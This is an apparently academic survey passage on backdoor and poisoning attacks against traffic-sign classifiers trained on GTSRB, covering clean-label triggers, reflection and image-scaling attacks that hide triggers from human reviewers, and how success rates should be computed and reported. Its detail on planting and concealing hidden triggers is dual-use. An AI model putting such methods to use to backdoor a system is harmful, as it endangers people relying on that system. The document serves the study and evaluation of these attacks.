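Keeping the labels correct does not always weaken an attack much. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) tests optimised triggers on GTSRB and three other datasets at a range of poisoning rates, and reports similar results with and without relabelling. However, optimised triggers can also fool unpoisoned networks, so the poisoning may not account for all of the attack's success.

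### The ceiling set by class size

A clean-label attack can alter only images of its target class, whereas a relabelling attack can draw on the whole dataset. The clean-label poisoning rate therefore cannot exceed the target class's share of the training images. The maximum is 0.54% (210 of 39,209) for the 20 km/h sign and 5.7% (2,250 of 39,209) for the 50 km/h sign, which is the largest class.

| Target class | Training images | Rate if 20% altered | Rate if 50% altered | Rate if all altered |
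|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h limit | 210 | 0.11% | 0.27% | 0.54% |
| Stop | 780 | 0.40% | 0.99% | 1.99% |
| 100 km/h limit | 1,440 | 0.73% | 1.84% | 3.67% |
| 50 km/h limit | 2,250 | 1.15% | 2.87% | 5.74% |

In practice the attacker has to poison much less of the class than the last column shows. When Turner and colleagues poisoned an entire class, the network relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified every ordinary image of that class. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, say the network should treat the trigger as sufficient but not necessary for the target class. It will learn this only if enough of the class remains unaltered.

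Readers can use the ceiling to check published rates. A clean-label attack on the standard GTSRB training set cannot have a rate of 5% unless it alters nearly all of one of the few largest classes. A reported rate that high is probably a percentage of the target class, or comes from a smaller version of the dataset. The ceiling does not apply to an attacker who adds new photographs of the target class, but adding them makes the class larger. Altering existing images leaves every class the same size, so counting the images in each class cannot reveal the attack, though it can expose relabelling.

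Converting a poisoning rate from a share of the target class to a share of the whole dataset can also introduce errors. Nguyen and colleagues state that 5%, 10% and 20% of their target class were 0.19%, 0.38% and 0.76% of the dataset, which implies a class of about 1,500 images. Their target class, the 30 km/h limit, has 2,220 images in the standard training set, which would make the rates 0.28%, 0.57% and 1.13%. They may have counted the class in one version of GTSRB and the total in another.

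### A wave across the sign

Barni and colleagues carried out one of the first clean-label backdoor attacks, on handwritten digits and then on traffic signs. For the digits they used a trigger that gradually brightens the image from one side to the other. That gradient was too hard to detect in photographs of signs, so they switched to a wave. To each pixel in column *j* of an image with *m* columns they added

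*v* = Δ sin(2π*jf*/*m*)

where *f* is the number of waves across the image and Δ is their strength on the usual scale of 0 to 255. With *f* = 6 and Δ = 20, the result is a set of faint vertical stripes that Barni and colleagues describe as almost invisible.

They used the 16 largest GTSRB classes, with about 1,000 training images each. Their network was LeNet-5, a small, old design that was about 98% accurate without poisoning. In each attack they added the stripes to 20% of the target class, or roughly 200 images, about 1.25% of the reduced training set. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 95% in every class.

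The stripes always had a strength of 20 during training, but some later tests used stronger ones. This adds little risk for the attacker, since nobody inspects the test images in advance. Each success rate below is an average over the seven source signs on which that attack worked best. With 16 classes there are 15 possible source signs, so the average leaves out the eight worst results. The average over all 15 must lie between 7/15 of the published figure, if the attack failed completely on those eight, and the published figure itself. The last column gives this range.

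| Target sign | Test strength 20 | Strength 30 | Strength 40 | Strength 60 | Possible average over all 15 signs at strength 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h limit | 73% | 81% | 79% | 83% | 34–73% |
| Another speed limit | 39% | 62% | 76% | 87% | 18–39% |
| A prohibition sign | 52% | 71% | 83% | 93% | 24–52% |
| A danger sign | 26% | 48% | 60% | 78% | 12–26% |

The 93% figure applies only to the seven easiest source signs, with stripes three times as strong as those in the training images, so it is not the attack's overall success rate on GTSRB. When the target was the 50 km/h limit, the easiest sources tended to be other speed limits.

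For the danger sign, strengthening the stripes only in the test images raised the success rate of the same type of attack from 26% to 78%. Barni and colleagues conclude that their network had learned to detect the stripes but often changed its decision only when the signal was stronger. Turner and colleagues found the same effect on CIFAR-10 with a faint corner pattern. Wherever the faint pattern succeeded more than 20% of the time, a fully visible version at test time succeeded almost always.

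Barni and colleagues found that altering more images improved their attack only a little on GTSRB, although on digits a larger share generally made it stronger. Later tests by Nguyen and colleagues also showed little improvement. With randomly chosen images, the sinusoidal attack on a ResNet18 succeeded 47.63% of the time with 5% of the target class altered and 48.67% with 20%. Either the network learns the sinusoidal stripes from very few images, or the stripes disturb its predictions even without poisoning. Testing the stripes on an unpoisoned network would distinguish between these explanations.

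Barni and colleagues also planted two backdoors at once, each with its own stripes and target sign. At test strength 40, the success rates were 80% and 56%, again averaged over the seven best source signs.

### Reflections as triggers

In *Reflection Backdoor*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) wanted a trigger that, unlike stripes, people would accept as part of an ordinary photograph, so they chose the reflections that appear in photographs taken through glass. Their attack, Refool, adds a second picture to the sign image *x* as *x* + *r* ⊗ *k*, where *r* is the reflected picture and the operation ⊗ *k* dims, blurs or doubles it, as a pane of glass might. The trigger is therefore a family of reflections, and the network has to learn what they have in common.

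Liu and colleagues chose 200 reflections from 5,000 candidate photographs by repeatedly poisoning a training set, training a network on it and keeping the reflections that caused the most errors. On GTSRB, this selection required images from every class and a network of the same design as the victim's. An attacker who supplies photographs of only one kind of sign would not have that access, though Liu and colleagues successfully reused the same reflections on other datasets.

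With 20% of the target class altered, Refool succeeded 91.67% of the time on GTSRB. The same study tested three other attacks without relabelling:

| Clean-label attack | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy (87.40% without poisoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflections (Refool) | 91.67% | 86.30% |
| Patch on images made harder to classify | 78.03% | 84.61% |
| Sinusoidal pattern | 73.26% | 82.64% |
| Plain patch | 24.12% | 83.33% |

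The order fits the explanation above, since the plain patch did worst and making the images harder to classify helped it a lot. Refool also succeeded between 87.98% and 91.81% of the time with four other target classes. Its effect on clean accuracy was less consistent, and with one of those targets accuracy was 81.29%, six points below that of the unpoisoned network.

However, Liu and colleagues used only part of GTSRB. They discarded every image less than 100 pixels high or wide, which left 13 classes and 4,772 training images. They give the poisoning rate as 3.16%, or about 151 images. If that is 20% of the target class, the class had around 750 images and made up nearly 16% of the training set. In the full dataset, 20% of a class is at most 1.15% of the training set. Without poisoning, their network was 87.40% accurate on clean images, about ten points below what a standard network gets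 on the full test set.

Differences of this kind make it hard to say how well any clean-label attack works on GTSRB. Three studies have altered 20% of a target class with sinusoidal stripes, and their results have little in common:

| Study | Version of GTSRB | Network | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barni and colleagues | 16 largest classes | LeNet-5 | 26–73%, depending on target; seven best source signs only |
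| Liu and colleagues | 13 classes, large images only | ResNet-34 | 73.26% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 43 classes | ResNet18 | 48.67% |

The last result is the closest to a standard GTSRB evaluation. It is also much lower than the figures that relabelling attacks usually reach.

### Images that change when resized

A label can be correct for the original photograph but wrong for the smaller version the network receives. The simplest way to shrink a photograph to the network's input size, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies pixels at regular intervals and ignores the rest. Shrinking an image from 800×800 to 64×64 pixels this way keeps 4,096 of 640,000 pixels, or fewer than one in 150. The small image can therefore differ from the large one in ways that someone looking at the large one would not notice. Reif (2024), in *The Image Scaling Attack and Unveiling its Risks in Traffic Sign Classification*,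 explains that scaling methods that give weight to every pixel resist such manipulation, but they are slower and may blur the result.

In *The Image Scaling Attack*, Reif, Stolz and colleagues (2025) tested three attacks of this kind on GTSRB. All three hide the change in the full-size training images, and the network receives it after resizing.

The first attack adds a hidden trigger, a small yellow shape, to images from any class and relabels them as the 100 km/h limit. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the network classified 99.03% of triggered test images as the target class. Its clean accuracy was 97.08%, compared with 97.14% for the unpoisoned network.

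The second attack has no trigger. It swaps classes 12 (priority road) and 13 (yield), so that every full-size picture of one sign turns into a picture of the other when the software shrinks it. The network then classified 98.41% of priority-road signs as yield and 99.58% of yield signs as priority road, and its overall accuracy fell to 84.94%. Reif and colleagues describe this as a clean-label attack, and the labels do match the full-size pictures a person would inspect. But the network trains on the shrunken pictures, in which yield signs are labelled "priority road" and vice versa, so for training purposes this is ordinary relabelling. The reported success rates are also error rates on unmarked signs, so any test of accuracy by class would expose them.

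The third attack is a clean-label backdoor. It hides a green rectangle, always in the same place, in some of the 100 km/h images and in no others. Reif and colleagues varied the share of the class that they altered:

| Share of 100 km/h images altered | Share of training set | Clean accuracy | Triggered test images classified as 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 97.14% | 3.31% |
| 5% | 0.17% | 96.47% | 22.85% |
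| 10% | 0.33% | 96.50% | 79.26% |
| 30% | 0.99% | 95.66% | 93.46% |
| 50% | 1.65% | 97.03% | 99.81% |
| 70% | 2.31% | 96.55% | 99.86% |

The first row shows the result for an unpoisoned network, a check that the sinusoidal results lack. This network put 3.31% of the marked images in the target class, about the share of test images that really are 100 km/h signs, so the rectangle alone did not make the network choose that class. The results in the rest of the column must be due to the poisoning.

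A plain patch with correct labels worked very well here, although it failed for Nguyen and colleagues and mostly failed for Liu and colleagues. The preparation of the data might explain the difference. Reif and colleagues kept two photographs from each track and expanded them to 108,828 images with rotations, crops and changes of lighting, but the rectangle stayed in the same position throughout. Many training procedures crop images at random after the attacker has added the trigger, which can move the trigger or cut it off. When Turner and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, a trigger in one corner became almost useless. The size and colour of the rectangle may also matter. The resizing trick does not explain the difference, since it only hides the trigger from people.

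At a 5% poisoning rate, the relabelling attack altered about 30 times as many images as the clean-label backdoor, because the relabelling attack's rate is a share of the whole training set. The study has no relabelling result at 1% or below, so it cannot show how many more images an attacker must poison when the labels stay correct.

GTSRB images are too small to hide many changes in, so Reif and colleagues first enlarged every one to 800×800 pixels. The risk is greater for datasets of high-resolution photographs, which people should check at the size the network receives. Reif and colleagues also tried their triggers as stickers on physical signs, but the percentages above all come from digital test images.

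### When every image is poisoned

Availability poisoning can also leave labels correct, but its purpose is to make the network fail on ordinary signs. Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a version called error-minimising poisoning on GTSRB. It adds faint noise *δ* that makes the training images easier to classify. The method alternates between adjusting the noise and adjusting a network's weights *θ*, and both steps reduce the same loss:

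min over *θ*, min over *δ* of ℓ(*f_θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with no pixel value changing by more than *ε*

Hapuarachchi and colleagues used one noise pattern for each class. A network trained on these images can classify nearly all of them correctly by recognising the 43 patterns. The loss is then so small that further training teaches the network little about what the signs look like. Ordinary photographs don't contain the patterns, so the network has learned almost nothing it can use to classify them.

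A ResNet18 trained on clean images had an accuracy of 99.90%. With noise on every training image, accuracy on clean images fell to 52.10% when *ε* was 4 out of 255, to 22.38% at 8 and to 10.6% at 16, where the noise became slightly visible. But leaving 5% of the training images clean kept accuracy above 90% at the same poisoning strength.

Such a small clean share has this effect because the noise patterns don't help the network classify clean images. A network that has learned only the patterns gets those images wrong, so their loss stays high and they dominate training, just as relabelled images do in a backdoor attack. To reduce that loss, the network has to learn the signs themselves. Five per cent of the training set was about 1,570 images, or 36 per class on average, and images within a GTSRB class are similar enough for a network to learn a lot from that many.

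The recovery may look better than it would on the official test set. Hapuarachchi and colleagues split the 39,209 training images into 31,367 for training and 7,842 for testing. Neither number is possible if every track of 30 photographs was kept together, so photographs of some signs must be in both sets. If they chose the 5% at random across the dataset, about seven in ten signs would have kept at least one clean photograph in the training data, and the network could then have recognised other photographs of the same signs. The overlap may also explain why the clean accuracy of 99.90% is higher than the best result on the official leaderboard.

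Error-minimising poisoning fails if too many unaltered images remain in the training set, whereas a clean-label backdoor needs unaltered images in the target class so that the network still recognises ordinary signs. An attacker who supplies only part of a training set could therefore plant the backdoor but could not do much damage with error-minimising noise. The noise is also fragile, as converting the training images to greyscale restored accuracy to above 99% at the two weaker strengths.

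Attack success rate does not apply to error-minimising poisoning, because the attacker adds nothing to the test images and has no target class. The relevant measure is the fall in clean accuracy. Someone could add one class's noise pattern to signs of other classes and count how many the network assigned to that class. The pattern would probably work as a trigger, but this would be a different attack. Hapuarachchi and colleagues measured only the errors on ordinary images.

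## Computing clean accuracy and attack success rate

An evaluator measures a backdoor by running the test images through the trained network twice, first unmodified and then with the trigger added. Every metric is a count of these predictions divided by a number of images. Papers differ in which images they count and how they define success, so the same predictions can give different success rates.

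In this example, an all-to-one attack on GTSRB is meant to make the network classify any sign with the trigger as a 100 km/h limit. Of the 12,630 test images, 450 show 100 km/h signs and 12,180 come from the other 42 classes. The class sizes are from GTSRB, but the predictions are hypothetical.

### The three formulas

Let *T* be the whole test set, *t* the target class, and *T′* the test images whose true class is not *t*. As before, *y* is the true class of image *x*, *f*(*x*) is the class the network predicts, and *G* adds the trigger.

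- Clean accuracy = (number of images in *T* with *f*(*x*) = *y*) ÷ |*T*|
- Attack success rate = (number of images in *T′* with *f*(*G*(*x*)) = *t*) ÷ |*T′*|
- Robust accuracy = (number of images in *T′* with *f*(*G*(*x*)) = *y*) ÷ |*T′*|

Suppose the network correctly classifies 12,377 of the 12,630 untouched images. Its clean accuracy is then 98.0%. The evaluator adds the trigger to the 12,180 images in *T′*. The network labels 10,962 of them "100 km/h", gives 974 their true class and assigns the remaining 244 to other classes. The attack success rate is therefore 90.0%, and robust accuracy is 8.0%.

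Wu and colleagues note that attack success rate and robust accuracy add up to at most 1. The network gives each image a single label, and the true class of an image in *T′* is never the target class, so no image can count towards both. The remainder, 2.0% here, is the share of triggered images that the network puts in a third class, such as a stop sign classified as a yield sign. Some of these are errors that the network would have made without the trigger. In others, the trigger caused the error but did not produce the target label. Wu and colleagues use the remainder to measure how well a defence restores the correct labels, and they found that the remainder tended to be larger on datasets with more classes.

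### Leaving out the target class

Turner and colleagues define attack success rate only over test images that do not already belong to the target class. If the target class is 100 km/h, for example, a network that labels a triggered 100 km/h sign as "100 km/h" is correct, so the attack has not caused an error.

Including those images raises the result. If the network still recognises all 450 of them, the example gives (10,962 + 450) ÷ 12,630 = 90.4% where the true rate is 90.0%. In general, if *s* is the true success rate and *q* is the target class's share of the test set, the inflated rate is

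*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*

On GTSRB, *q* is 3.6% when the target class is the 100 km/h sign. On a dataset with ten equally sized classes, *q* is 10%, so a true attack success rate of 90% is measured as 91%.

These errors are small, but they grow as the attack gets weaker. A trigger that never works would appear to succeed 3.6% of the time on GTSRB and 10% of the time with ten classes. If a defence cut the true rate to 1%, the inflated GTSRB figure would be 4.5%, mostly from correctly classified 100 km/h signs. Barni and colleagues averaged their success rates on handwritten digits "over all the test digits", which, read literally, includes the target digit.

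Many definitions leave unclear whether test images from the target class are counted. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) defines the rate as the percentage of test samples containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target label. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses "the fraction of triggered inputs misclassified as the target". An image of a 100 km/h sign cannot be misclassified when 100 km/h is the target, so this wording keeps those images out of the numerator, but they could still be in the denominator. If they are, the example gives 10,962 ÷ 12,630 = 86.8%, and even a perfect attack could not score above 96.4%.

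Readers can sometimes detect the mistake from the published figures. If the evaluator includes the 450 target images in both metrics, each one counts as both a successful attack and a correct classification. In the example, the attack success rate would be 90.4% and robust accuracy 11.3%, which add up to more than 100%.

### Why there are two main numbers

The attacker has two aims, and either can fail without the other. Clean accuracy estimates whether the network would pass the customer's acceptance test in the outsourcing scenario that Gu and colleagues describe. Attack success rate measures whether the trigger works afterwards.

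Qiu and colleagues trained one VGG19 network on clean GTSRB data and another on poisoned data, with a white triangle in the bottom left corner as the trigger. The clean network had a clean accuracy of 98.84%. The poisoned network had an attack success rate of 99.87%, but its clean accuracy was 98.95%, so choosing between the two on clean accuracy would favor the one with the backdoor.

A high attack success rate can be just as misleading without clean accuracy. A broken network that labels every image as the target class, "100 km/h", has an attack success rate of 100%, although the trigger has no effect on it. Its clean accuracy of 3.6% shows that it is broken. Less extreme cases occur in published results. Liu and colleagues tried their reflection attack on five GTSRB target classes, and the one with the highest success rate also had the lowest clean accuracy. Ranking these networks by success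 rate alone would therefore put the one most likely to fail an acceptance test at the top.

Averaging the two numbers hides which aim the attacker missed:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 km/h example | 98.0% | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| Stronger trigger, but poor on ordinary signs | 90.0% | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| Labels everything "100 km/h" | 3.6% | 100.0% | 51.8% |
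| Unpoisoned, unaffected by the trigger | 98.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The first two networks have the same average, but a customer who knew that GTSRB networks normally reach 98% clean accuracy would reject the second. The broken network scores higher than the sound one. Composite scores for defences, which combine changes in the two numbers, should be interpreted with the same care.

### What counts as a success

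Researchers have used "attack success rate" for at least five different calculations. To make them easier to compare, the table breaks the example down by type of sign. The last three columns show how the network labels the images after the trigger is added.

| True class | Test images | Correct without trigger | "100 km/h" | True class | Another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 270 | 267 | 27 | 234 | 9 |
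| Seven other speed limits | 3,720 | 3,660 | 3,646 | 37 | 37 |
| The other 34 classes | 8,190 | 8,013 | 7,289 | 703 | 198 |
| All except 100 km/h | 12,180 | 11,940 | 10,962 | 974 | 244 |
| 100 km/h | 450 | 437 | 450 | (450) | 0 |

The number in brackets repeats the 450 to its left, because for these images the target is also the true class.

For a targeted attack, researchers usually count the images classified as the target class, which gives the 90.0% above. An untargeted attack has no target class, so they count any wrong label as a success. In the example, that gives (10,962 + 244) ÷ 12,180 = 92.0%, or 1 minus robust accuracy. The two rates are close here because the trigger nearly always leads to one class. If a trigger covered the whole sign and the network's predictions were uniformly random across the 43 classes, 97.7% of the labels would be wrong, but only 2.3% of the images would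 be assigned to any given target class.

Counting wrong labels also credits the attacker with the network's ordinary errors. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, allow for this by measuring the relative drop in accuracy,

1 − *A*_backdoor / *A*_clean

where *A*_backdoor is the accuracy on triggered images and *A*_clean the accuracy on untouched ones. They reproduced the attack on American signs that gives each marked sign a random wrong label, and reported a clean accuracy of 85% and a success rate of 99.2%. Accuracy on marked signs must therefore have been about 0.7%. For the two targeted attacks in the same paper, on face and speech recognition, they counted images that reached the target. The paper's three success rates thus rest on two different formulas.

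The choice of formula matters most when the network often misclassifies clean signs too. Gu and colleagues retrained their poisoned American network on Swedish signs, and its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on marked ones. Counting wrong labels gives a success rate of 38.4%, while the relative drop is 17.8%. The unpoisoned Swedish network's accuracy fell from 72.7% on clean signs to 70.2% on marked ones, so the same two formulas give 29.8% and 3.4%. The 29.8% would look like a moderately successful attack, although this network has no backdoor. The relative drop can also be negative. The unpoisoned network's accuracy was 69.5% on clean information signs and 71.9% on marked ones, a relative drop of −3.5%.

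An all-to-all attack needs its own count because each class has a different target. The attack succeeds on an image if the prediction equals *η*(*y*), the class the attacker assigned to the true class *y*. No images have to be left out, since *η*(*y*) is never *y*. When Gu and colleagues shifted every handwritten digit to the next one, the attack failed on 0.56% of marked images on average, and between 0.18% and 0.99% depending on the digit. On GTSRB the same rule would give 43 pairs, each with its own rate. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* defines the rate for a single pair as the number of triggered source-class images classified as the target, divided by the number of source-class images in the test set. For GTSRB that denominator ranges from 60 to 750, depending on the class.

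The formula has to match the rule the attacker used. In GTSRB's numbering, the class just before the 100 km/h limit is the sign that ends an 80 km/h limit, which has 150 test images. If an evaluator scored the example as an all-to-all attack, nearly all the successes would come from those 150 images, and an attack that works 90% of the time would score at most about 3%.

The fifth calculation removes ordinary errors one image at a time. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, count only images that the poisoned model classifies correctly before they add the trigger. For a targeted attack they also leave out the target class, so the rate is

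(number of images in *T′* with *f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*G*(*x*)) = *t*) ÷ (number of images in *T′* with *f*(*x*) = *y*)

In the example, the denominator falls from 12,180 to 11,940. The table does not show how the model classified the 240 removed images when the trigger was added, so it gives only a range for the attack success rate. The rate is 10,722 ÷ 11,940 = 89.8% if all 240 were classified as the target, and 10,962 ÷ 11,940 = 91.8% if none were.

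This version doesn't count an image as a success for the trigger if the network already mistook it for a 100 km/h sign. It also exposes the broken network that labels everything "100 km/h". That network gets no image in *T′* right, so the denominator is zero and the success rate is undefined. The drawback is that the test images depend on the network, so the rates for two networks, or for one network before and after a defence, may refer to different sets of signs. A network with low clean accuracy would also be tested mainly on easy images.

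These are the results for the example:

| What the evaluator calculates | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Images reaching the target, target class left out | 10,962 ÷ 12,180 | 90.0% |
| The same, target class included | 11,412 ÷ 12,630 | 90.4% |
| The same, target class only in the denominator | 10,962 ÷ 12,630 | 86.8% |
| Any wrong label, target class left out | 11,206 ÷ 12,180 | 92.0% |
| Any wrong label, all test images | 11,206 ÷ 12,630 | 88.7% |
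| Relative drop in accuracy, all test images | 1 − 1,424 ÷ 12,377 | 88.5% |
| Images reaching the target, first classified correctly | Depends on the overlap | 89.8–91.8% |
| Images reaching the target, other speed limits only | 3,646 ÷ 3,720 | 98.0% |
| Images reaching the target, stop signs only | 27 ÷ 270 | 10.0% |

The overall rates range from 86.8% to 92.0%. That gap is enough to change the order of two attacks in a results table, but too small to make a strong attack look weak. The choice of source signs affects the rate far more.

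### A failed class inside a good average

In the example, the overall success rate is 90.0% even though the attack fails on nine out of ten stop signs, because stop signs make up only 2.2% of the triggered images. If the attack had worked on 98% of stop signs, the overall rate would have been 92.0%. A reader who saw either figure would probably assume that the trigger worked on stop signs, the usual example of why such attacks are dangerous.

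The opposite error is possible when the attacker poisons only one class. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, put a box-shaped trigger on GTSRB images from one or more source classes and relabelled them as the 20 km/h limit. They then measured how often the trigger worked on the source classes and how often it worked over all classes. The results are averages of five runs:

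| Source classes poisoned | Poisoned images | Success on source classes | Success over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 99.6% | 54.6% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| 3 | 600 | 98.6% | 74.9% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 99.1% | 83.1% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 99.4% | 95.8% |

Success on the source classes is almost the same in every row, so measuring only that rate would miss that the trigger works on about half of all signs in the first row and nearly all of them in the last. Using more source classes raised the overall rate much more than adding images from one class did. With 2,000 poisoned images, the overall rate was 67.1% when they came from one source class and 95.8% when they came from ten.

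Which column to report as the attack success rate depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants every sign to be classified as a 20 km/h limit, the rate is 54.6%. If the attacker cares only about the source class, the rate is 99.6%, and the change in how other signs are classified is a side effect that might expose the backdoor.

Tang and colleagues avoided most of this side effect with a class-conditional trigger, which they also put on correctly labelled images from other classes. It worked on 97% of source-class images and 12.1% of images from other classes. Since no GTSRB class makes up more than about 6% of the test set, the success rate over all classes would be below 18%, which would make an attack that nearly always worked as intended look weak.

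*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) measures the side effect separately, as the "class collateral damage rate". For attacks on CIFAR-10 with a single source class, the researchers added the trigger to the 1,000 test images of each of the eight classes that were neither source nor target, and counted how many were classified as the target. Many of the classifiers had substantial rates for some classes, which the paper attributes to those classes' resemblance to the source class. On GTSRB, an attack on one speed limit sign might also affect the others for the same reason, so a separate rate for each class is more informative than one rate for all non-source signs.

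Rates in the same table can also refer to different sets of images. Xiang and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 attacks with one, three and nine source classes, and calculated each success rate over test images from the source classes only, which numbered 1,000, 3,000 and 9,000. For one trigger and network, the rates were 92.4%, 99.5% and 86.5%. Each rate measures how well the attack achieved its aim, but the 86.5% covers nine kinds of object and the 92.4% only one.

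*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that an attack on one chosen source class succeeded 69.3% of the time, and an attack on any class except the target succeeded 30.7% of the time. The corresponding clean accuracies, 84.3% and 88.5%, also have different denominators, because the first covers only the source class. The paper gives chance level as 5%, so even the second attack's success rate was well above chance.

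### Averaging by image and by class

An overall success rate is a weighted average of the rates for the separate classes. If class *c* has *n_c* triggered test images and success rate *r_c*, the usual calculation is

average by image = Σ *n_c* *r_c* ÷ Σ *n_c*

so a class with more photographs has more influence. The alternative gives every class the same weight:

average by class = Σ *r_c* ÷ (number of classes)

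The average by image and the average by class are equal on a balanced dataset such as CIFAR-10, but they can differ widely on GTSRB. Six GTSRB classes have only 60 test images each, 360 in total. Suppose the target is still the 100 km/h limit, and the trigger always fails on those six classes but always works on the other 36. The average by image is then 97.0%. If the trigger fails instead on the six largest classes, which have 4,230 images, the average by image drops to 65.3%. The average by class is 85.7% in both cases because the trigger works on 36 of the 42 classes.

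Both averages are valid. The average by image estimates how often the trigger would work on a photograph drawn at random from the test set, and the average by class estimates how often it would work on a kind of sign drawn at random. One unusual sign can shift the second average by more than a percentage point, because the smallest classes contain photographs of only two physical signs. An average that leaves classes out, such as the one over the seven best source signs for the wave trigger, estimates neither of these rates.

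A single figure for clean accuracy can also hide damage to one class. Xiang and colleagues say the attacker's second aim is high accuracy on clean images of every class, but they report a single figure for the whole test set. In Gu and colleagues' results for the bomb trigger, the published average accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, but the unweighted average of the three class accuracies fell by 4.3, from 89.7% to 85.4%. The published averages were probably weighted by the number of images in each class, which would have reduced the influence of the speed-limit signs, where the loss of accuracy occurred.

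### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a success rate, and recalculate it under another definition, only if the report gives at least the following:

- the target class, the source classes, and the rule for choosing the target if there is more than one
- the trigger used in the test, including its strength if that differs from training
- how many test images from each class carried the trigger, and whether the evaluator left out target-class images or images the network had already misclassified
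- what counted as a success, and whether any average is by image or by class
- attack success rate and robust accuracy, with counts as well as percentages, and the worst source class shown separately
- clean accuracy for the poisoned network and for an unpoisoned one trained in the same way, both overall and for the source and target classes
- the baseline rate and the variation between training runs

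In the example, the target class was the 100 km/h limit, and the evaluator added the trigger to all 12,180 test images from the other 42 classes. The network classified 10,962 of them (90.0%) as the target and 974 (8.0%) as their true class. The attack had its lowest success rate on stop signs, where it succeeded on 27 of 270 images. Clean accuracy was 98.0%.

Publishing the full predictions would be better still. Two 43-by-43 tables, one for untouched images and one for triggered images, are enough to calculate every metric described here except the one restricted to images the network first classified correctly, which requires both predictions for each image. A plain text file with 12,630 lines, each giving an image's true class and the two predictions, would cover every metric and be smaller than a high-resolution photograph.

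## Checking whether a reported success rate means anything

A 90% attack success rate is evidence of a backdoor only if the same trigger succeeds far less often on an unpoisoned network. The evaluator therefore needs to train a control network with the same design and settings on clean data, then test it on the same triggered images. The control network's attack success rate is the baseline rate.

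### The trigger on an unpoisoned network

Gu and colleagues ran this control for the attack that assigns a random wrong label to American signs with a yellow square. The attack has no target class, so any wrong answer counts as a success.

| Network | Errors on clean signs | Errors on signs with the square | Relative drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 10.0% | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Poisoned | 13.6% | 98.7% | 98.5% |

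The relative-drop formula gives 8.9% "success" for a network with no backdoor. This doesn't undermine the 98.5% in the second row, but it would cast serious doubt on a score of 15%. The square lowered the unpoisoned network's accuracy more on speed-limit signs (from 88.3% to 72.6%) than on warning signs (from 91.0% to 87.2%). American speed-limit signs may have been affected most because their number is in the lower half, where Gu and colleagues put the square.

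The control matters more for the network that Gu and colleagues retrained on Swedish signs. They point out that the unpoisoned Swedish network shows no similar drop. This is true on average (72.7% to 70.2%), but its accuracy on warning signs fell from 68.1% to 50.8%, a relative drop of 25.4%. The backdoored network's accuracy on those signs fell from 63.5% to 40.9%, a relative drop of 35.6%, so most of the apparent damage to warning signs would have occurred without any poisoning.

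Gu and colleagues' best-known result is that their poisoned network read 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed limits, but they don't report how often an unpoisoned network makes the same mistake. Their random-label experiment gives an upper limit for that rate. The unpoisoned network there recognised 81.3% of stop signs with the yellow square, so it can have read at most 18.7% of them as speed limits. The poisoning must therefore account for at least 71 of the 90 percentage points.

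Triggers also cause errors in unpoisoned networks, because they hide or change parts of the sign. A patch over the first digit of a 30 km/h sign leaves a red ring with a zero in it, which fits several other limits equally well. Blur removes digits and icons but leaves the outline and colour, so the network tends to choose another sign of the same shape. Rotation can change what a sign means. The arrow on a "keep right" sign points down and to the right, and a 45-degree turn makes it point straight down or straight to the right. Such errors can also occur without an attacker. Stallkamp and colleagues found that graffiti and reflections explained a few of the mistakes by the committee of networks that won their competition. The baseline rate therefore depends on the target as well as the trigger. A patch that hides digits will probably make the network mistake more signs for a speed limit than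 for a stop sign.

On GTSRB, Reif and colleagues tested their trigger on eight networks they had not poisoned, with the 100 km/h limit as the target. These are four of them:

| Unpoisoned network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the trigger | Triggered images labelled "100 km/h" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight convolutional layers, ReLU | 97.14% | 89.65% | 3.31% |
| The same with LeakyReLU | 95.13% | 84.23% | 5.50% |
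| ResNet50 | 96.51% | 84.72% | 2.79% |
| VGG19 | 92.45% | 76.11% | 2.98% |

If any wrong label counted as a success, the trigger would score 23.9% on a VGG19 model with no backdoor. Counting only images that the model assigns to the target class gives a much lower figure, which is a good reason to prefer that measure.

The last column is not exactly the baseline rate, because Reif and colleagues put the trigger on all 12,630 test images, including the 450 that show 100 km/h signs. For the LeakyReLU network, 5.50% is about 695 images. At most 450 of these can show 100 km/h signs, so at least 245 came from other classes, and the baseline rate is at least 2.0%. For the first network, all 418 images could show 100 km/h signs, so the baseline rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.4%.

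Reif and colleagues also report identical control figures, to two decimal places, for their yellow and green triggers. They probably tested only one of the two on the unpoisoned network, which would leave the other without a control.

### Subtracting the baseline

Let *s* be the attack success rate and *b* the baseline rate. The simplest correction is the difference *s* − *b*, in percentage points. When *b* is large, an evaluator may prefer

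(*s* − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*)

which estimates how often the attack works on the images that the trigger alone would not have sent to the target. With *s* = 95% and *b* = 40%, the difference is 55 points and the second formula gives 91.7%. Neither should replace the two original rates. A trigger with a baseline rate of 40% is already a fairly good evasion attack, and a reader who saw only the corrected figure would not know that.

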